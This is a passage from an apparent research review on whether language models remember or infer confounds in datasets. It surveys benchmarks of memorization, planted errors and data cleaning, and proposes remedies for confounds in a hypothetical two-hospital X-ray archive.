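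To separate memory from inference, the researchers used data from a chemical process whose published diagram labels the variables X1, X2 and so on. They gave the model only those labels, so a correct diagram would have had to come from memory. Such a clean test is rarely possible for confounds, because without the words "bird" and "water" the model has nothing to infer from.

*LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) found that disguising variable names made many well-known diagrams harder to identify. However, the paper relied on another language model to estimate how identifiable each diagram was, and it concludes that its audit cannot determine whether memorization contributed to the results.

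*Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) concludes more firmly that its system reasons rather than retrieving a memorized diagram. The paper's strong evidence for this is that the system made many more errors when it received only the variables' names, or only their descriptions, than when it received everything. But a model may also need several clues to recall something it has stored, as Calderon and colleagues' results on reverse questions suggest. The drop in accuracy therefore fits both explanations.

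### Using cases from after the training cutoff

A model can't have memorized an event that happened after its training text ends. Bordt and colleagues showed GPT-4 the NASDAQ share index on 20 consecutive days and asked for the next day's value. Its typical error was 0.07% in 2020, before its training cutoff, and 1.30% in 2022, after it. Assuming that the index would stay the same gave an error of 1.20% in 2022, so GPT-4's apparent skill at forecasting the 2020 values had been memory.

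Results on causes are more mixed. In *CRAB*, Romanou, Montariol and colleagues (2023) gave models news articles and asked which of four events had contributed most to a later one. GPT-4 scored 63.3 out of 100 on events before January 2022 and 44.5 on later ones. When it sorted pairs of events into four levels of causal strength, it scored slightly higher on the later events, 46.7 compared with 43.1. The events came from only 20 news stories, and the later stories may have been harder. Flan-Alpaca, a much smaller model, also scored lower on later events in the multiple-choice questions, dropping from 44.1 to 35.4.

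Srivastava and colleagues compared two causal diagrams of similar size. A method based on a language model had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, from 0 to 1) of 0.93 on Asia, an old and popular diagram, and 0.54 on a diagram of Alzheimer's disease that appeared after the model's cutoff. Memory may explain the difference, but so may the Alzheimer's diagram being less certain. The five experts who contributed to it disagreed substantially, and it keeps any link that at least two of them supported.

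These tests also stop working once models have been trained on the events they use. Current models' training text covers events from 2022, so repeating the CRAB experiment on these models would no longer separate memory from inference. Researchers therefore keep collecting new material. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) built 6,922 causal questions from recent web articles. *Before the Action* (2026) reconstructs what researchers knew before they reached a conclusion, removes later information, and asks models for hypotheses.

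Testing a model on a dataset published after its training cutoff does not rule out memory, because the training text may already describe the same kind of confound. If a new collection of mushroom photographs showed every poisonous species on dark soil, a model that named the background as a confound would still be repeating advice that has been in print for two decades. A case helps distinguish inference from memory only if both the dataset and the kind of confound are absent from the training text.

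### Renaming and reversing

Another approach is to keep the problem but change its appearance. In Bordt and colleagues' results, GPT-4 lost 8.4 points on the memorized tables when the column names were removed and the numbers rescaled. It lost 15.5 points on the new tables, which it had not memorized, so the names were clearly helping in some way other than by prompting its memory of a particular table. A column called "age", unlike one called "X1", lets a model use general knowledge about age and income. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) likewise treats names as a source of prior knowledge in numerical prediction.

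A fall in accuracy after variables are renamed is weak evidence of memorization. *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and reliable LLM priors* (2025) replaced the variable names in known causal diagrams with animals, colours or atoms. One method's F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.46 on the Asia diagram, but the paper does not attribute the fall to memorization. *Caliper* (2026) includes a question about whether a drug causes freckles and gives the percentages needed to work out the answer. A model correctly answered no with near certainty, then gave the wrong answer when symbols replaced the words. It may have answered the original question from general knowledge that drugs seldom cause freckles, without doing the calculation.

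Equations are easier to disguise without removing their meaning. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) rearranged physics equations from a popular benchmark to make a different quantity the unknown. A formula for kinetic energy, E = ½mv², would become one for mass, m = 2E/v². The systems had to find each formula from the data, the variable names and a description of the problem. The best system solved 31.5% of the 111 rearranged problems. On the familiar versions, a small model's error dropped suddenly within a few attempts, which the researchers take as a sign of recitation.

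The language models in those systems were small or old even in 2025, so 31.5% doesn't show what current models can do. Rearranging the equations also disguises them only slightly. *A-SR* (2026), which uses the benchmark, cautions that rearranged equations can keep recognizable patterns and that the descriptions still provide useful information. A model that remembers the formula for energy needs only a line of algebra to find the one for mass, so its answer would draw on both memory and inference.

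Reversing a familiar relation makes memory and evidence point to different answers. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this with invented college applications. Models had to discover the admission rule from examples, which admitted students with an A in mathematics in the normal version and students with an F in the reversed one. Three of the four models tested still found the reversed rule when it was simple. When the rules combined more conditions, average scores on the reversed versions fell below 15%. The normal versions also became harder with more complex rules, so the conflict with expectations does not explain the whole drop.

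A test designer can reverse a known confound in a written description of a dataset, without collecting any data. For example, the designer might write that every waterbird photo has a dry field in the background and every landbird photo has a lake. A model that warns about waterbirds on water is repeating the known confound from memory. If it points out that water now goes with landbirds, it has at least used the description, though it may have mentioned backgrounds only because they are a famous confound.

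### Planting a confound

For HypoBench, Liu and colleagues planted rules instead of confounds. They covered five kinds of data, including college admissions, shoe sales and voting, and wrote examples that followed the rules. Some examples stated the relevant facts openly and others buried them in ordinary prose. The score is

HDR = FDR × RC,

where HDR is the hypothesis discovery rate, FDR is the share of the relevant features that the model found, and RC is how accurately, from 0 to 1, it described their effects. A model that found four features out of five and scored 0.75 on their effects would get 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, or 60%. The score does not penalize false suggestions, so a long list is at an advantage.

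The best model scored 93.8% when a single feature determined the outcome and there was no noise. With complicated combinations of features, the best score was 38.8%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well score higher.

A more lasting result is that models shown no examples scored below 20% on voting and personality, but above 50% on the simplest versions of college admissions and shoe sales. Nobody had published those rules, but the models could guess them because they were the sort of rule one would expect. Planting a confound in a dataset rules out memory of that dataset, but not knowledge of what such datasets are usually like. If experimenters plant a coloured border that marks one hospital's X-rays, a model may name it because it resembles the metal token.

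Planted confounds can also be too arbitrary. Nothing about birds suggests that one class should have a yellow box to the left of a red one, so a model without data could name that confound only by luck. A fair test needs confounds that are new but can be inferred from the description. For example, the description might mention that one hospital replaced a cracked detector plate in March, and the images from before March would all have a faint line.

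It also matters who invents the test items. The second half of LLM-SRBench has 128 equations that combine standard terms with invented ones, and the best system solved 28.1% of them. Shojaee and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the invented terms and judge whether they were new, and two experts then checked that the equations were plausible. Terms that one language model readily produces may be easier for other language models to find than terms from a laboratory, and the same would apply to confounds.

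Marking the answers is also difficult. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) plants causal mechanisms in data that it generates from public tables, and notes that a proposal can be valid without matching any planted mechanism. A proposal can also mention the right variables but get the direction or the conditions wrong. A model asked about the X-rays from before March might answer "differences between scanning dates", and the markers would have to decide beforehand whether that is specific enough.

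### Why the two are hard to separate, and when it doesn't matter

Most useful answers probably draw on both memory and inference, as when a model applies what it has read about detector faults to a hospital that no text describes. Counting such an answer as memory alone would set an impossible standard for inference, since engineers also rely on what they have read.

A confound's presence in the training text does not prove that a model remembered it, and a case from an old, obscure paper may be effectively new to the model. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that models reasoned no better about causal statements that had appeared in their training text. It could not determine whether the models had failed to learn the relations or had learned them and failed to use them.

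A remembered confound is still useful to a designer whose data contain it, because randomizing it helps equally whether the model read about it or deduced it. Srivastava and colleagues similarly argue that most new studies combine familiar variables with new ones, so a model that only remembers the links between the familiar ones can still save a researcher time. They recommend combining the model's suggestions with statistical analysis of the data, which raised the F1 score on the Alzheimer's diagram from 0.54 to 0.67.

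Whether a model remembered or inferred an answer matters when a designer uses that answer to judge what else the model would catch. If the model named the token from memory, the designer can't tell from that answer whether it would have noticed the greys.

### A test with matched documentation

To measure the role of memory directly, researchers can compare confounds that differ in how much people have written about them but are otherwise alike. No published study appears to have done this, although one could easily exist under another name.

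Published confounds would be hard to match, because people tend to write about the ones that are strong and easy to see. It would be better for researchers to decide by chance which ones get written about. Bordt and colleagues say they would have preferred to insert datasets into the training text at random, and Feng and colleagues inserted invented causal relations in this way. For confounds, the test could proceed as follows:

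1. Engineers invent faults of scanners, file formats and labelling procedures that a knowledgeable person could suspect from a description of the data.
2. The researchers plant each fault in a set of images, with the same association with the label. They keep faults that cost an ordinary classifier about the same accuracy when the association disappears, and that people notice about equally often.
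3. They pick half of the faults at random and write articles that describe how each misleads a classifier. For the other half, they write articles of the same length about the same equipment that don't mention the fault.
4. They train an open model further on all the articles, mixed with ordinary text.

The researchers would then score three abilities in separate sessions, so that a question about one would not reveal the answer to another. For naming, the model gets the description and lists 20 confounds. For recognition, it judges each real fault and an equal number of false ones. For finding, it gets the images and their records.

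Suppose the model names 50% of the documented faults and 30% of the others. Solving the earlier formula for m gives

m = (D − U) / (1 − U) = (0.5 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.29,

so the model would have remembered about 29% of the documented faults and inferred the rest of those it named. This assumes that memory and inference work independently, which is doubtful if a half-remembered article makes a fault easier to infer. If the model recognized both groups equally well and named the documented ones more often, the articles would mainly have affected what came to mind. If it also found both groups equally well in the data, designers could make up for the missing articles by supplying records.

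To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 30%, the researchers would need about 93 faults in each group. Inventing that many plausible faults would take a lot of work.

An easier version could compare two models from the same developer, one trained before a confound became public and one trained after. The studies of camera and compression traces from 2025 and 2026 would suit this. Suppose the older model names such traces in 10% of its lists and the newer one in 45%, while naming of similar but still unpublished confounds rises from 12% to 20%. General improvement accounts for about 8 points of the 35-point rise for the published traces, and publication may account for the other 27. The models would also differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the random assignment.

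### SpuriVerse as a source of confounds

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects 124 misleading cues, such as ski poles that lead a model to answer that a walking person is skiing. The cues come from errors on existing tests rather than from papers about shortcuts, so they are less likely to be famous. The researchers started with 11,225 image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of the errors to a misleading cue, and human reviewers agreed on 194 of those.

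For each of these, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They kept the cue if at least one of three models was 30 percentage points or more less accurate with it. With so few images, some cues could have passed by luck. A model that is right 70% of the time with or without the cue would show such a drop in about 11% of cases, and testing three models makes it more likely that at least one will. But most of the cues are probably real. On the generated images that contained them, 15 models answered only 23–51% of questions correctly, compared with 64–85% on ordinary images from the same tests.

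To use the collection, researchers could describe each task without its images, ask a language model what might mislead a classifier, and check whether its list includes the known cue. They could then count the earlier documents that describe each cue as misleading, and pair well-documented cues with poorly documented ones of similar strength. The 124 cues would make at most 62 pairs. If researchers treated these as two groups of 62, and the model named 50% of the cues in one group and 30% in the other, they would detect the difference a little under two thirds of the time.

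The larger obstacle is that all the cues concern what is visible in the scene. Yang and colleagues sort them into six categories, none of which covers sensors, files or annotation. Objects that usually appear together account for 33.1% of the cues, and large or striking objects that draw attention away from the right one account for 37.1%. GPT-4o also proposed the cues before people reviewed them, so a cue that language models tend to overlook was less likely to be included. The collection could show whether documentation matters for visible cues such as ski poles and umbrellas, but researchers would still have to introduce confounds such as dead pixels and lenient labelling rules themselves.

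## Giving the model data, records and hints

A model that has only a description of the two hospitals has to recall or guess what might be wrong with their X-rays. A designer can also give it the files and software to analyse them, so it can look for the fault. Most tests of this use tables instead of images, and many of the faults in them are ordinary errors rather than confounds. But they show how often a model notices a fault when it has the evidence.

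### Problems that users found in public datasets

*DCA-Bench* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collects 221 real problems that users or maintainers had reported on eight dataset platforms, including Kaggle and Hugging Face. In one case, the documentation announced 194 stories but the data file contained 190. The researchers gave language models the files as they were before the fix. A model succeeded if it identified the reported problem and pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence. GPT-4o marked the answers, and in a check it agreed with human markers on 90 out of 92.

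Each problem came with three hints of increasing detail. For the miscounted stories, the first hint was that some quantities did not match. The second also identified the two files involved, and the third added that the number of stories differed from the number of answers. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model found.

| Model | No hint | Kind of problem | Plus files involved | Plus some context |
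|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 41.6 | 47.5 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.8 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4 | 10.9 | 27.1 | 34.8 | 67.4 |

A short hint about the kind of problem helped the models far more than the file names did. The models could evidently find many of these faults once told what kind to look for. But GPT-4 wrote the hints from the known answers, and the researchers checked them. Someone designing a new dataset doesn't have that knowledge, so the first column is the relevant one for them.

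Even 30% may overestimate how often a model would find a fault that nobody has noticed. These problems came from public discussions, which the models may have read in training. The scoring also ignored false alarms, so a model got full credit if it reported the right problem among several imaginary ones.

Huang and colleagues break down results by problem type only for GPT-4, the weakest of the four models, and they combine all four levels of help. One problem can belong to several types.

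| Type of problem | Number | Found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear or missing documentation | 52 | 45.7 |
| Corruption visible within the file | 40 | 45.6 |
| Missing values | 15 | 40.0 |
| Faulty scripts | 15 | 30.0 |
| Wrong values | 71 | 29.6 |
| Disagreement between files | 44 | 28.4 |
| Corruption that takes outside knowledge to recognize | 59 | 25.4 |

Obscure artifacts are more like the types at the bottom of the table. For example, someone can notice that the range of greys differs between hospitals only by comparing their image collections, because no single image is wrong.

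Huang and colleagues also tried retrieval, which had helped models with rare trivia, by letting two of the models search tutorials and other general material on dataset quality. Without hints, DeepSeek-R1's success rate hardly changed (29.4%) and DeepSeek-V3's fell to 12.2%. The researchers suspect that the material was too generic and distracted the models from the files.

### Errors planted in three tables

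Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2025), in *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets*, planted the errors themselves, so they knew exactly what the models should find. They used three popular tables from Kaggle and put three systematic errors in the training data of each:

- In the Titanic table (408 rows), they recorded half of the women who survived as men, gave half of the married women who died an age between 2 and 8, and cut the fares of passengers with titles such as "Dr." or "Lady" to a tenth.
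- In a table of meat consumption by country (9,160 rows), they set poultry to almost nothing in eight separate years, gave eleven landlocked countries very high fish consumption, and inflated total consumption in six countries between 1997 and 2004.
- In a table of hotel bookings (100,000 rows), they added 10 days to the lead time of every booking in 2016, marked all of one channel's bookings in 2017 as non-refundable, and deleted the country for 70% of Portuguese guests in 2016 and 2017.

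The lead time is the number of days between booking and arrival.

GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash worked on the tables. Each could run Python code and submit a corrected table any number of times during a run. A fixed program trained a classifier on each submission and returned the classifier's score on clean test data. Each model had six runs per table. A run ended after 200,000 tokens, and its best submission counted.

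No model recovered all the performance lost to the errors. On the hotel bookings, every model improved the classifier's score by less than 1%, and none detected the 10 extra days, even though the instructions included a general warning that the data contained structural errors, with "strange drift in the data" as an example.

The models usually began by printing the first few rows, an overall summary, and counts of negative and missing values. They rarely compared one part of the table with another. A same-day booking has a lead time of zero, so after the shift in lead time, no 2016 booking could have a lead time below 10. Comparing the shortest lead time in each year would have exposed this, provided the other years included some last-minute bookings.

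General knowledge helped only partly with other errors. Claude noticed that the fish consumption recorded for landlocked countries such as Afghanistan and Nepal was implausibly high. Its code, as printed in the paper, lists six landlocked countries and multiplies their high values by an arbitrary 0.3, but only two of the six were among the eleven countries with planted errors. Claude took the list from memory, although it could have looked for the unusual values in the table.

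Bendinelli and colleagues also gave the task to two data scientists, who had an hour for each table, and tested Gemini with ten times the budget. The figures are percentage improvements in the classifier's score.

| Table | Data scientists | Gemini, 200,000 tokens | Gemini, 2 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 6.2 | 3.69 | 8.88 |
| Meat consumption | 2.5 | 1.51 | 1.79 |
| Hotel bookings | 0 | 0.08 | 1.90 |

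Two data scientists scored 0% on the hotel bookings in one hour, so the result is hard to attribute to something peculiar to language models. The test was small, but the errors were evidently difficult for anyone who had not planted them. Improvement measures repair, so a person or a model could notice an error and still score zero.

The larger budget helped considerably on two of the tables. Some of that gain may be luck, because more tokens allow more submissions and only the best one counts. The scores on clean data were also valuable help, which a team that doesn't know what is wrong with its X-rays wouldn't have, because it has no clean set to test corrections on.

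In a further test, a weak hint named the affected columns or groups, and a strong hint described the errors. For the hotel bookings, the weak hint named the three columns and added that nothing from 2015 was wrong. The strong hint mentioned a systematic bias in the 2016 lead times. Hints generally helped, but a weak hint sometimes led a model to apply a harmful correction to a column it would otherwise have left alone. A designer who asks a model about "the scanner" on a vague suspicion may likewise get a confident but unhelpful answer.

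### What agents still missed in 2026

The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at writing and running code. Newer results on related tasks suggest that the underlying difficulty has shrunk but not disappeared.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, tested how well eight models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, repaired public tables. In a table of films, 190 entries had three consecutive years instead of one release year, and the middle year was correct in 167 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired 91% of these entries. The researchers then replaced the names of films and people with invented ones made of English words and left the years unchanged. The model's success rate fell to 18%, and the other three commercial models showed the same pattern. The entries still contained the correct year, so the models had apparently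 been relying on memorized facts about the films.

Finding errors depended less on familiar names than repairing them did. In a table of hospitals, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's F1 score for repairing names and locations fell from 0.88 to 0.16 when the names were nonsense syllables, while its score for finding the errors fell from 1.0 to 0.73. That is encouraging for a designer, who mainly needs the model to find the problem. But nearly all these errors were an "x" in place of a letter or digit, which a reader can spot by looking at a single cell.

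Access to more of the data could make memory unnecessary. A system that used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write cleaning programs for the whole hospital table scored at least 0.96, whether the names were real or invented. Each hospital had several rows, and the correct value usually appeared in another one. The same system scored at most 0.03 on the film table, where the missing identifiers and credits appeared nowhere in the table. Similarly, a model given a whole X-ray archive will not learn from it which script processed which image if the archive holds no trace of that.

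A model may also override the data with what it learned in training. Yang and colleagues made a table that listed false directors for well-known films, such as Stanley Kubrick for *Taken*, and counted these as the values to preserve. When asked only to clean the table, GPT-6.1-Sol changed 53 of the 57 false names to the real director. It changed none when told that evidence in the table took priority over general knowledge. The same instruction reduced Qwen3.8-Max's changes from 56 to 23. A designer whose archive is unusual should therefore tell the model that the archive's records take priority, and still check the answer.

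General knowledge is useful when an error contradicts it. Shrestha (2026), in *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, planted wrong brands in 500 product listings. A language model found them with an F1 score of 0.833, compared with 0.721 for a simple rule, because it could draw on general knowledge of which brands make which products. The two performed equally well at matching duplicate products, which needs less of this knowledge. A dead column of pixels doesn't contradict general knowledge about pneumonia, so that knowledge wouldn't help a model find it.

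Agents also have more trouble with faults that raise no error message. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agents on 120 scenarios, 40 of which involved data that was out of date, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. Every agent did worst in this category. The best agent handled 29 of these 40 scenarios, compared with 76 of the other 80. Three of the five agents gave India's 2011 census figure as its current population, although the data included the year.

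Simple automatic checks can catch some of these faults. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), a program merged three files of measurements incorrectly and produced a table 260 times too long. The program didn't crash, but a fixed rule that flags any table that grows more than fivefold caught the error. *Fail Loudly* (2026) describes a system that validates an agent's work as it runs. This system gave wrong answers without warning in 289 of 1,054 tasks, more than a quarter, compared with 405 for an earlier agent that already checked its own plans.

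### Retrieving the project's own records

Suppose the two-hospital archive contains six confounds. Hospital A has the metal token, its own range of greys and a labelling program that counts "possible pneumonia" as pneumonia. Very ill patients lie down for their X-rays. A script resized Hospital B's images twice. A cracked detector plate left a faint line on some of Hospital A's images until engineers replaced the plate in March. Pneumonia is more common in winter, so the line is correlated with the disease.

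The simplest way to reduce a model's dependence on memory is to let it read the project's maintenance logs, issue trackers and dataset documentation. A log entry about a new detector plate in March gives the model the date and location of a change. The model still has to rely on memory for the fact that cracked plates can mark images, but manuals and textbooks cover that. The documentation for A's labelling program might state how the program treats uncertain reports.

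This remedy is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for it. The disappointing result with general guides in *DCA-Bench* is only weak evidence against it, because those guides contained nothing about the particular dataset. The mammogram records from which GPT-4o identified photometric interpretation are a closer precedent, although the researchers had chosen the fields. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a similar use of records to check labels. A language model audited 1,047 answers to medical calculations, using each patient's notes and a description of how the original answer had been derived. It ran five times on each case, and the system combined the verdicts by a large majority vote. Given similar descriptions, an auditor could compare the labelling rules of two hospitals.

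A search of the records for "misleading cues in X-rays" would not find the entry "plate 2 swapped", because the engineer who wrote it had no reason to mention images or pneumonia. Searching by machine and date would probably work better, as would giving the model the whole log if it is short enough. The records would not reveal the double resizing if the team had deleted the script and nobody had written down what it did.

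### Asking about each stage from sensor to label

The designer can also replace the single open question with one for each stage that the data passed through: positioning the patient, taking the image, exporting it, converting and resizing it, choosing which images to keep, writing the report and turning the report into a label. For each stage, the designer asks the model what might differ between the hospitals and whether that difference could correlate with illness. The clearest benefit is that asking how reports become labels might lead the model to name the lenient labelling program.

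The best support for asking a model about specific stages is indirect. In *DCA-Bench*, telling a model the kind of problem raised its success by 16 to 24 percentage points. A question about resizing gives a similar hint if resizing is the problem. However, the benchmark's hints were always right, whereas most of a designer's questions will concern stages where nothing went wrong, and language models tend to say yes.

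A hypothetical example shows the trade-off. Suppose two of seven stages each contain one harmful difference, and the model finds each difference with probability 0.30 when asked an open question and 0.52 when asked about the right stage, as DeepSeek-R1 did with dataset problems. Asking about every stage then raises the expected number of differences found from 0.60 to 1.04. But if the model also raises a plausible false concern at half of the other five stages, someone has to check an average of 2.5 false concerns. The extra checking is worthwhile if it only requires opening files, but not if it requires recalling patients.

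*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) presents a related system in which language models follow structured procedures to compare all of a benchmark's files with one another. It attributes many lasting errors to creators who assume that their own choices are self-evident. The same habit could leave a list of stages incomplete, because people tend to omit steps that seem too trivial to mention.

One such step is opening a file in a spreadsheet. Yang and colleagues found signs of this in Rayyan, a benchmark of medical articles whose "clean" version serves as the answer key. In the clean version, 1/1/13 had become 1/13/01, and all 722 corrected dates followed the same pattern. When the researchers compared a sample with PubMed, a database of medical papers, the year was wrong in 43 of 44 dates in the answer key and right in 42 of the 44 supposedly dirty ones. Yet 94% of the repairs credited to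 an automatic cleaner came from reproducing this conversion. Someone who listed only "collection", "cleaning" and "labelling" as stages would have had no prompt to suspect the spreadsheet.

### Screening recorded fields before asking for explanations

Both of those remedies rely on the model to name the right fault. In screening, a program first measures how strongly each recorded field is associated with the label, and the designer asks the language model to explain only the strong associations. In the hotel table, a routine comparison of every column by year would have included the lead times even if no one suspected them.

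*Data AUDIT* (2023) screens medical images in this way, using two properties of each field: utility, which is how much information the field gives about the label, and detectability, which is how well a model can read the field from the image. A field needs both to become a shortcut. The paper tested the method on images with inserted artifacts and on hundreds of trained models, and reports that it reliably identified almost invisible artifacts. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) extends the approach to other kinds of data. Screening therefore has the most direct experimental support of the four remedies, at least for artifacts that some field records.

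A standard measure of the information that a field F gives about a label Y is

I(F; Y) = Σ p(f, y) log₂ [p(f, y) / (p(f) p(y))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of values. In the invented archive, the uncertainty about whether an image shows pneumonia is 0.62 bits, and knowing the hospital removes 0.14 of them. Like Cramér's V, this figure says nothing about the reason for the association.

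Screening also can't distinguish between fields that all identify the hospital. Scanner manufacturer, software version and file format would each score exactly 0.14 if they differed between Hospitals A and B in every image. The designer should screen again within each hospital, where such fields no longer vary. If the image files record the patient's position, it should stand out at Hospital A. Screening within Hospital B is nearly hopeless because it has only ten cases of pneumonia. If B used two detectors equally often, a split of eight to two or more uneven among the ten cases would arise by chance about 11% of the time.

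With many fields, some will also look suspicious by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 100 irrelevant fields would produce about five false alarms, and a language model could probably find a plausible explanation for each. It is safer to repeat the screening on images not used in the first round before asking for explanations.

A real association may still be harmless. *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* (2026), which screens the text that language models receive from other programs, notes that a model may not use a pattern that predicts the label, so it removes the suspicious pattern and measures how far accuracy falls. For the X-rays, the team could shift the grey levels in a set of test images and see whether the classifier's answers change.

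Explanations can go wrong too. In *VERITAS* (2026), agents found a strong correlation (0.71) between a genetic feature of tumours and their appearance in scans, but it disappeared once they adjusted for tumour grade. *VERITAS* attributes the adjustment to a general rule about confounders, which the agents applied without considering whether grade lay on the path from cause to effect. Similarly, a model might recommend removing all signs of lung cloudiness because it is strongly associated with pneumonia.

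### Randomizing low-level variation without naming each factor

The team can also skip the search and vary whole classes of low-level properties, such as brightness, contrast, sharpness, noise, size and compression. This doesn't require anyone to have recorded the fault or thought of it. On ImageNet, varying colour and sharpness in training also weakened traces of compression, resizing and camera type, which suggests that the protection can spread to related artifacts. But those were ordinary photographs, and the evidence for X-rays is less direct.

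Random changes on top of an existing difference only blur it. Suppose, for simplicity, that all of Hospital A's images are 5 levels brighter than all of B's, so that brightness identifies the hospital perfectly. The team now shifts each image by a random amount between −r and +r. From brightness alone, the best possible guess at the hospital is right with probability

0.5 + 5 / (4r), for r of at least 2.5.

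If r is 5, the guess is still right 75% of the time, and if r is 20, about 56%. By contrast, the team could erase the token and paste it at random until it carried no information. To do the same with brightness, the team would have to know that brightness was a problem and first set all images to a common level.

Stronger variation gives more protection, but heavy blurring or noise could hide pneumonia that appears only as a faint clouding. The team should increase the variation gradually and check how well the classifier detects mild cases.

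Low-level variation can't change a label or whether a patient is lying down or standing. It would also do little to hide the metal token, a bright object that remains visible in a slightly blurred image.

### The four remedies on the two-hospital archive

The table applies the four remedies to the six confounds. The entries are judgments based on the evidence above, since none of the studies tested all four remedies on one archive.

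| Confound | Project records | Questions by stage | Screening | Broad randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal token | If a protocol mentions it | Likely | Only as "hospital" | Little help |
| Range of greys | If export settings survive | Likely | If the file records the setting | Weakens it |
| Faint line until March | Yes, from the log | Possible | If the files record date and detector | Weakens it at best |
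| Double resizing | If the script survives | Possible | Only as "hospital" | Weakens it |
| Lying down | If a protocol mentions it | Likely | If the file records position | No help |
| Lenient labelling | Yes, from the documentation | Likely | Only as "hospital" | No help |

Naming a confound only as "hospital" is still useful, because the team learns that something about the hospitals is dangerous and can balance the disease rates, even if it never identifies the double resizing. Balancing doesn't correct the labels, so the team would still have to discover the lenient labelling another way.

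It makes sense to start with screening, which takes only a short program and shows which machines, dates or sites need explaining. The designer can then search the records for those and use the results when asking the model the stage questions. Moderate randomization can run from the beginning, since it doesn't depend on the results of the other steps. Asking for rarer answers through verbalized sampling might add a few ideas at the question stage, but it cannot add facts about the archive.

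All four would miss some confounds. Suppose a clerk at Hospital A once removed duplicate X-rays, keeping the later image for patients with pneumonia and the earlier one for everybody else. Later images show more signs of treatment, such as drip lines, and changes in brightness don't hide these. The clerk left no note, and the files no longer show which images had duplicates. A model might well generate a question about how the hospital handled duplicates, but nobody could answer it.

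The trained classifier may still contain evidence of such a confound. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into individual features, to a classifier for chest X-rays. They automated the search for spurious features and then trained the classifier not to rely on them. In a deliberately confounded dataset, the group the confound had harmed most reached the highest accuracy the researchers thought possible. This approach needs no log or recorded field, but it requires correctly judging which features are spurious, which is easier for a drip line than for a slight difference in greys.

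If that isn't possible, the team can test the classifier at a hospital that contributed no images. If the clerk's selection misled the classifier, its accuracy may fall there among patients who have not yet been treated. If it does, the team will know that its list is missing a confound, but not yet which one.
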